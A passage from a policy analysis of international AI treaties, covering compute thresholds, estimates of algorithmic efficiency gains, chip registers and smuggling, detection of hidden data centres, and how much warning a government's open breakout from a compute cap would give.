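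The framework that followed has not made the rules much clearer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, and argues that it is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the executive order as an involuntary system of advance approval. Other countries could not model a treaty on an unpublished framework or check whether an American company had met its terms.

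If a compute threshold had required Anthropic to notify the government before training Mythos, officials could have prepared tests while the model was still in development. They would still have needed to judge its abilities before deciding whether to approve its release. The EU already requires notice but not approval. The United States briefly required approval, without a general duty to notify the government. A licensing system would need both notice and approval, and in the United States it would probably need an act of Congress.

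### Regulating the company

The counting problems have led some lawyers to prefer rules for large AI companies over rules for individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie essay that proposed a trigger based on yearly spending, uses OpenAI's o1 as its main example. The model appeared in September 2024, around the time of Newsom's veto. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before answering, whereas many people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run. The model improved further when it had more time to think. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

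Ball and Ramakrishnan write that lawmakers would have to decide how to count training compute. For example, if a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, they would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, they would have to decide whether all of that use counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that American states would answer them differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

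Rules for companies could also cover risks that don't come from any one model. A company might have to protect its algorithmic secrets or watch for employees who try to sabotage its safety systems. The same duties would apply to a research model it never releases, such as the one in the Hugging Face incident. This approach would cover only about five to ten American companies. California already does this in part by using a revenue test to reserve its heaviest duties for large developers.

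For reporting and risk management, using a company's total AI spending seems better than relying on training compute alone. A company can shrink one model's compute total by moving work into synthetic data or distillation, but it cannot easily hide its total AI spending from its auditors. Countries would find it hardest to check the spending of a rival's military laboratories, which have no revenue and publish no accounts.

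Experts disagree about how much to rely on compute thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society, surveyed in the autumn of 2024. Some respondents valued compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others thought that developers could game them and that they would soon stop working. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The questionnaire may have encouraged support for thresholds in general because it did not ask whether they were a good idea.

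That agreement supports the European design, where crossing the threshold leads to tests and a developer can contest the result. It counts against a flat ban like the one in MIRI's draft. But respondents also generally agreed that current tests of AI abilities are limited and that no reliable methods for estimating risk exist. This is MIRI's reason for using a fixed number.

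## Whether better algorithms make a fixed threshold obsolete

Some of the specialists Schuett and colleagues surveyed expected compute thresholds to stop working soon. The usual reason is that algorithms and training data keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to build a model of a given ability. A limit that blocks a dangerous model today might therefore allow an equally dangerous one a few years later.

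Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year. To catch the same ability after *t* years, a threshold *T* must fall to:

**T ÷ g^t**

A common estimate of *g* is 3. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years and about 3 × 10^15 after 20 years, the period for which ControlAI hopes to prevent superintelligence. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs 3 × 10^15 FLOP in about seven seconds. Some researchers think *g* is closer to 10 or 20, in which case the threshold would have to fall much faster:

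| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^20 | 10^5 |
| 20 | 5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^18 | Less than one operation |

The last column extrapolates the formula and is not a forecast. Nobody can train a model with less than one operation, and even 3 × 10^15 FLOP is enough to train only a tiny model, with perhaps 5 million parameters and 100 million tokens of training text. Llama 3.1 405B has about 80,000 times as many parameters, and a model that small could hardly store the same knowledge. The formula also assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and helps small runs as much as large ones, but the measurements cover little more than a decade, and some evidence suggests that small runs benefit less.

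A fixed threshold could still fail within a few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that better algorithms weaken a ban by making dangerous models possible both below the threshold and on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

ControlAI, for example, would not require a compute licence for a site with fewer than about 100 H100s, which can perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If *g* is 3, such a site could match one of today's 10^25 FLOP models with a year-long run after just under two years of progress. If *g* is 10, it could do so after 11 months. MIRI would set its ban at 10^24 FLOP and leave 16 chips unsupervised, and the same calculation gives about 18 months if *g* is 3 and eight months if *g* is 10.

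### How researchers estimate the rate

Most estimates of *g* come from comparing already-published models. The figure of 3 goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. The paper fitted a scaling law in which models can use their parameters and data more efficiently each year. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *g* about 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

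This estimate covers only pre-training. Ho and colleagues also warn that their rate implies a saving in compute of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, larger than any they observed. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since written in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the method also assumes all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. This assumption is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

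For a newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then had to work out how much of the improvement came from compute alone. For this they used three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. At constant compute, the ability of frontier models rose by 0.297 points a year, so:

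**g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

The range is 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama families, which have only 12 models between them. The first two families suggest a factor of 4 or 5, but Llama 3.1 suggests 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the fastest well-known estimate. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of several scores, he tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach it, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

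Results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000, so neither summary is very reliable. Scher expects a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a factor of about 40 a year.

A critic replied to Scher that the method was too sensitive to small choices and that newer models may have been trained specifically for the tests. But the critic also thought the figure of 3 was too low, and forecast about a 13-fold drop over the year to September 2026.

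Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with fewer resources but does not let them reach higher ones. A factor of 20 or 60 may therefore be about right for a treaty meant to stop a known ability from spreading, but too high for one meant to stop anyone from going beyond the best existing models.

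Other estimates fall between these extremes. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including improvements in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of how fast the price of reaching a given test score falls. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that study found a factor of about 3 for models that anyone can download.

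### Large runs gain more than small ones

Studies of published models usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed newer features one at a time and measured how much extra compute the models needed to reach the same score. Most features cut compute by less than half. Their benefits also overlapped, so together they cut compute by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

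The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. Modern transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold saving. Another factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs.

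Together, these two changes account for 88% of the explained progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. In total, better algorithms cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 a year. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the reduction over roughly the same period might be only a factor of 20.

If this pattern holds, *g* will shrink as the threshold falls, because many improvements do little for the small runs that remain legal. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make improvements harder to discover. A method that works well in a large run can look useless in a small one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some of these methods made small models worse.

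There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that AI improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. And *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute would change what researchers work on. Researchers outside universities now have little reason to perfect small runs, but a treaty would give them one.

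*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence from small training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, which combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined saving was only a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and they think careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

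The estimates lead to very different thresholds:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | 10^25 FLOP threshold after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Depends on scale | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 10^20 |
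| Scher, expected rate | 20 | 2–200 | 3.1 × 10^18 |

The figures differ partly in what they measure. The lowest come from small runs without modern post-training, while the highest includes distillation and longer reasoning. A negotiator might reasonably plan for a factor of 3 to 10 in the first years of an agreement and hope for a lower factor later if the ban held.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

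Llama 3.1 405B scored below 30 on Scher's index in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released 14 months later, scored 65.9 with about a tenth of the training compute. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP automatically covers the weaker model but not the stronger one.

More efficient pre-training explains only part of this gap. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also gain from reinforcement learning after pre-training and from more computation before each answer. A training compute threshold can include the reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to answer questions, because that isn't part of training.

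When Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the largest case they knew of. That small share is now a weaker reason to leave fine-tuning out. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their scale, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Counting every stage of training would still have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

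No rule that counts only training compute can account for the capability a model gains at inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on Scher's index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the extra training and how much from the longer answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that this kind of training and the length of answers both grew within the same few months, when progress sped up.

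Each further gain from longer reasoning usually requires multiplying the amount of computation, so the largest gains could be expensive. Barnett suggests that reaching dangerous abilities this way might require clusters so large that a treaty would already monitor them. But Scher argues that cost will rarely stop a criminal, and cites a paper in which AI produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If so, the need for extra inference would be a barrier only for the hardest tasks.

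The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter, which regulators can adjust as the link between compute and risk changes.

Recent models support Hooker's doubt about training compute as a proxy for risk, but Heim and Koessler's reply still holds when the threshold is used as a first filter. Ranking two models wrongly does little harm if the filter catches both, whereas a ban based on the same ranking may forbid the safer model and allow the more dangerous one.

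### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A treaty could schedule reductions in its threshold from the start, for example by dividing it by three every January. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can prevent a permanent reduction by withholding approval. With an automatic schedule, the threshold would fall unless both agreed to stop it.

The parties would still have to choose a rate. If they assumed a factor of 3 a year and the true rate was 10, after three years the treaty would allow runs 37 times too large. If the true rate was 2, the limit would be 3.4 times stricter than necessary. For anyone who thinks the most capable models could cause extinction, the second mistake is much less serious, so it would make sense to start with a fast schedule and let the parties slow it by agreement.

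They would also need a way to check the rate once the ban had stopped developers from training new frontier models. Inspectors could choose an existing model and measure each year how little compute approved researchers needed to match it. The result would depend heavily on which model they chose. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

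A low starting limit can partly replace a schedule of reductions. Each tenfold reduction makes the limit last 2.1 years longer if *g* is 3, one year longer if it is 10 and about nine months longer if it is 20. This helps explain MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI says its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, not to freeze AI at its present level, and hopes that the unacceptable level lies above the best existing models. Nobody knows even roughly how much compute superintelligence would take, but if it would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a fixed limit of 10^24 would last about eight years if *g* is 3 and four years if it is 10.

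No schedule for lowering the threshold can continue forever, because the threshold would eventually reach the computing power of ordinary devices. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so many people would sooner be able to afford the computing power to train such a model.

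### Slowing the algorithms themselves

Restrictions on research, such as those in MIRI's draft, would slow the algorithmic progress that causes the problem. If they reduced *g* from 3 to 1.2, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need to fall only to 2.6 × 10^23 after 20 years, instead of 3 × 10^15. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

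The findings about data make such restrictions harder to design. If much of the progress comes from better data, a rule limited to algorithms would miss a large part of it, while a rule that included data might affect many companies that only collect and filter text. Patel and Han also relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better datasets simply by testing many options, in which case restricting human researchers would not be enough.

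A compute cap should slow research somewhat even without such rules, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best improvements require large runs. But an earlier study by Barnett, which Scher cites, found that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, which suggests that many useful ideas take little compute to discover. The two findings are compatible, because a small experiment can produce an idea that helps only in a large run. A cap would delay the benefit of such ideas, but people could keep accumulating them until somebody broke the agreement and used them all at once.

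### Adding tests of ability

Another response is to set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its methods. In principle, such a threshold would not have to be lowered as algorithms improve, but Heim and Koessler consider effective compute much harder to measure than training compute. Published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the limit.

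Testing what models can do avoids that calculation. Tests can identify a small model that has become dangerous through better algorithms, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, provided that examiners let it reason for as long as a determined user would. But it is hard to choose which small models to test, because a regulator cannot examine every model below the threshold and a developer with something to hide will not volunteer its models. Tests also come only after training, an objection MIRI raises.

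Governments could use tests to set the threshold, however. If examiners found a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the parties would know that the ability requires no more compute than that. They could then lower the threshold from that level as methods improved. A threshold set this way is easier to defend than one chosen without evidence.

### Who reaches new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency helps large developers as well as the small ones discussed in the replies above. They describe an "access effect", in which more people can afford to train a model of a given performance, and a "performance effect", in which a given budget produces a better model.

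The access effect can be large. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. But the same progress let the biggest spenders build much better systems. Ho and colleagues provide a rough measure of this performance effect for language models. At constant training compute, better methods alone would raise ability by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. A developer held at a fixed cap might therefore keep improving its models at about half the usual speed.

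Pilz and colleagues conclude that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models from the largest developers. Governments that watch those developers will have some time to prepare before the abilities spread. Suppose the first dangerous model costs $1 billion and a criminal group can spend $1 million. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by 49%, the group will be able to afford such a model after about 4.6 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of 10 a year, it will take about 2.6 years. During that time, the leading developers could use their own models to find and fix security flaws.

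Preparation will not work equally well in every field. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biotechnology, where better AI would not necessarily provide a defence. A lead in performance also matters less once a weaker model is good enough to do serious harm. The delay disappears if the leading developer publishes its model or someone steals it.

Their argument is a good defence of a threshold that rises with the frontier, like the one Erben and colleagues recommend for the EU. If examiners see new abilities early, it matters less that smaller companies later match an older model while training below the threshold, as long as somebody else is preparing for those abilities to spread.

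The same argument barely supports a permanent ceiling, which would remove the leaders' main advantage. If everyone had to stay below 10^24 FLOP, whoever had the best algorithm might be the first to reach a new danger, perhaps in a small secret project. A ceiling therefore depends on lowering the limit, slowing research, and testing to find where the danger begins.

The two kinds of threshold quickly diverge. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and kept up with the frontier would reach 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold tied to that level would drop to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period, more than 3,000 times lower.

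Audits under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could follow the frontier until a safety institute found a model too dangerous to continue developing. The treaty would then also need a compute ceiling to keep other developers from reaching the same ability. The ceiling would have to start at or below the compute used to train the failed model and fall each year, because developers could reach that ability with less compute as algorithms improved. The 2025 version lets the safety institutes revise the threshold, but it does not require them to start lowering it after a failed audit.

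## What a chip register can detect, and the breakout problem without stock caps

Whether a treaty raises or lowers its threshold, other countries need to know who has enough chips to cross it. A government could defeat a chip register by keeping some chips off it and training on them in secret. It could also register every chip, follow the rules for years, then leave the agreement and use the registered chips for a forbidden run. Better records and inspections help against secret chips but do much less about an open breakout, because everyone already knows where those chips are and the question is how long the run will take.

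### From the factory to the register

Chips that have not yet been sold are the easiest to register. A ledger like the one Sastry and colleagues outline could track each chip from the factory by its identifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors test such records by checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

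The sample can be fairly small. If 1% of a country's registered chips have gone missing, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing wrong is:

**0.99^n**

If 1% of registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 5% chance of finding none of the gaps, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If only 0.1% are missing, they need about 3,000 checks to bring the chance down to 5%. The calculation assumes that an owner cannot fill a gap with a chip from somewhere else, so inspectors have to arrive with little warning and be able to tell one chip from another.

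Chips already in use are harder to register because their records are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's past sales from its revenue and the prices of its chips, then compares the result with Nvidia's own statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. Counting all manufacturers, Epoch AI puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. A chip that gains less than an H100 from 8-bit arithmetic would count for more at 16 bits.)

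Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If these five companies declared their chips honestly, the register would cover most of that computing power. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on, so the register would also have to record who rents them.

The register would also need constant updating. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, one family of chips. That was a tenth of the computing power the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

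Epoch AI could not match about 4.5 million of the 20 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.1 million of these are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a million H100s could still complete a larger training run than any of the proposed treaties would allow.

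### How many chips have already escaped

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and enforcing those restrictions has tested how well chips can be tracked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

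The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The first gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, which are close given how uncertain both are. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025).

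Two of the biggest cases of suspected chip diversion show which checks work. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 came to light because someone compared deliveries with a physical count, although nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. In the other case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent many of them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to put so many servers, so an inspector who visited the supposed destination would have had good reason to ask questions.

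Customs records offer a cruder check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests smuggling but doesn't identify the chips or buyers involved. Customs records also miss chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

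The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. A chip can pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone switches it on, so a register that tracked chips only as far as the first buyer would miss most diversions.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raised a different problem (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese developers reportedly use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally permit this. The register may list the right location for those chips, but only the rental records would show who was training on them.

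Fewer chips would probably escape a treaty that China had signed than are smuggled under export controls. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, so its police have had no reason to help stop the smuggling. But the chips already smuggled in would be missing from American sales records, and many are in small lots. These small lots are a much bigger problem for a low threshold than for a high one. Epoch AI's list includes one order of 2,400 chips. At 40% utilisation, 2,400 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 12 days to reach 10^24, where the ban in MIRI's draft begins.

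### Location checks in American law

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way of checking where advanced chips are after export. That could mean inspections, company statements or a signal from the chip itself, known as a ping. In November the act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

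The American chip industry's trade association described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia, a member of the association, has not confirmed this publicly.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, finds two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could take a year to impose the requirement. It could also settle for audits, which the bill describes only as "periodic", and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

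The bill has a more basic limit for a treaty, because it covers only chips that go abroad. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. China would be very unlikely to accept a register that left those chips out.

A ping is also only as trustworthy as the chip that sends it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-technology alternative, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could start immediately if governments let them in. Pings are much cheaper for millions of chips, so a sensible register might combine widespread pings with inspections of a random sample.

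### Finding an undeclared cluster

If a government has hidden chips from the register, others must look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this gets harder as the cluster shrinks. The last column of the table adds the largest run that each cluster could complete in a year at 40% utilisation:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What the building looks like from outside | Largest run in a year |
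|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for its size | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified buildings from satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a poor one for the 10^24 or 10^25 that several treaty proposals use. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a government that disguised its data centre might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

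Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant 10 MW load is easy to tell apart from an office block's, but not from that of a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have counted. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, far too many to search.

As chips become more efficient, data centres with a given amount of computing power will become harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a yearly improvement of about 1.6-fold in chips' performance per watt. At that rate, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold more than 100,000 in five years. The paper concludes that inspectors should track chips from the factory rather than look for data centres.

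The case for tracking chips is stronger if developers can spread a training run over many small sites. The largest such run so far has been tiny by frontier standards, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) deliberately assumes that distributed training will eventually work almost as well as training in one place. If it does, rules that cover only large data centres will fail.

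Suppose a government keeps each hidden site to 9,000 H100s, just below the size that satellites can reliably detect. One site alone can reach 10^26 FLOP within a year. Reaching 10^27 in a year takes nine sites at 40% utilisation, or 36 if slow connections between them cut utilisation to 10%.

Spreading training across more sites makes each building harder to find, but it also makes the project harder to keep secret. Whoever runs it must still obtain 80,000 to 320,000 chips without leaving a trace in the sales records, then staff and power every site. Baker and colleagues point out that searches of suspicious buildings work poorly against scattered training, but checks on each chip's history and reports from whistleblowers can still expose it.

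### Putting several checks together

No single check is good enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The layers matter because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the violation would go undetected 12.5% of the time. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that threatens whistleblowers will also prepare its staff for interviews. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat will choose whichever kind of violation is hardest to detect. Even excellent monitoring inside declared data centres is of little use if nobody is looking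 for undeclared ones.

The checks that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. Anyone on a secret project of that size might reveal it, or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues expect these checks to weaken as AI takes over more of the work. A government could also restrict a secret project to a small, vetted group.

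Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could do so after about five years of serious work. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, optimists thought checks built into hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought them impossible. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on sales records, inspectors and informants.

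Even if the sensors worked, a government could use their margin of error to hide work done on registered chips. Inspectors would use the sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done and compare it with what the owner declared. If inspectors could miss 6% of the total, the error Larsen and Dean hope to reach in auditing company logs, the owner of a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000. At 40% utilisation, those 60,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. The same percentage error on a smaller stock would hide much less work.

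### How much warning a breakout would give

A government that breaks out openly does not need to fool anyone. It expels the inspectors, takes its chips off their permitted work and starts training. If other countries notice on the first day, the time they have to respond is the length of the run:

**warning time = threshold ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)**

At 40% utilisation, a million H100s perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP each second. They reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days and 10^27 in about 29 days. With 10,000 H100s, the government would need about 290 days to reach 10^26.

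Turning the formula round gives the largest stock that leaves a chosen amount of warning:

| Threshold | 30 days' warning | 90 days | 180 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 H100s | 320 | 160 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 960,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 | 79,000 |

To leave six months' warning of a 10^26 FLOP training run, a country could therefore have at most about 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 103,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. With 1.7 million, a 10^26 FLOP run takes less than two days and a 10^27 FLOP run takes 17 days.

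Whole countries have far more. If the United States has 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and China has 10%, they have roughly 14 million and 2 million. With all of those chips running at 40% utilisation, the United States could reach 10^27 FLOP in two days and China in two weeks. Neither could realistically stop all its other computing and link every chip into one run, but even a tenth of the American stock would reach 10^27 FLOP within three weeks.

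The formula may understate the warning time in some cases. Under MIRI's draft, chips that serve finished models would have only slow connections between them. If those connections reduced utilisation to 4%, a million H100s would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP instead of three. The government could avoid this delay by rewiring the data centres first, but that would also take time.

More importantly, a dangerous system may take far more compute than the legal limit. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but superintelligence would take 10^28. A run on a million H100s would pass the limit within an hour, then need another 289 days to reach 10^28. A low threshold therefore gives other countries an early warning as well as a rule to enforce. Nobody knows how large the gap is, though, and it shrinks over time. If each year algorithms became three times more efficient and the government's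 stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the 289 days would fall to 39 after one year and five after two. A treaty that restricted research and chip production would slow both trends.

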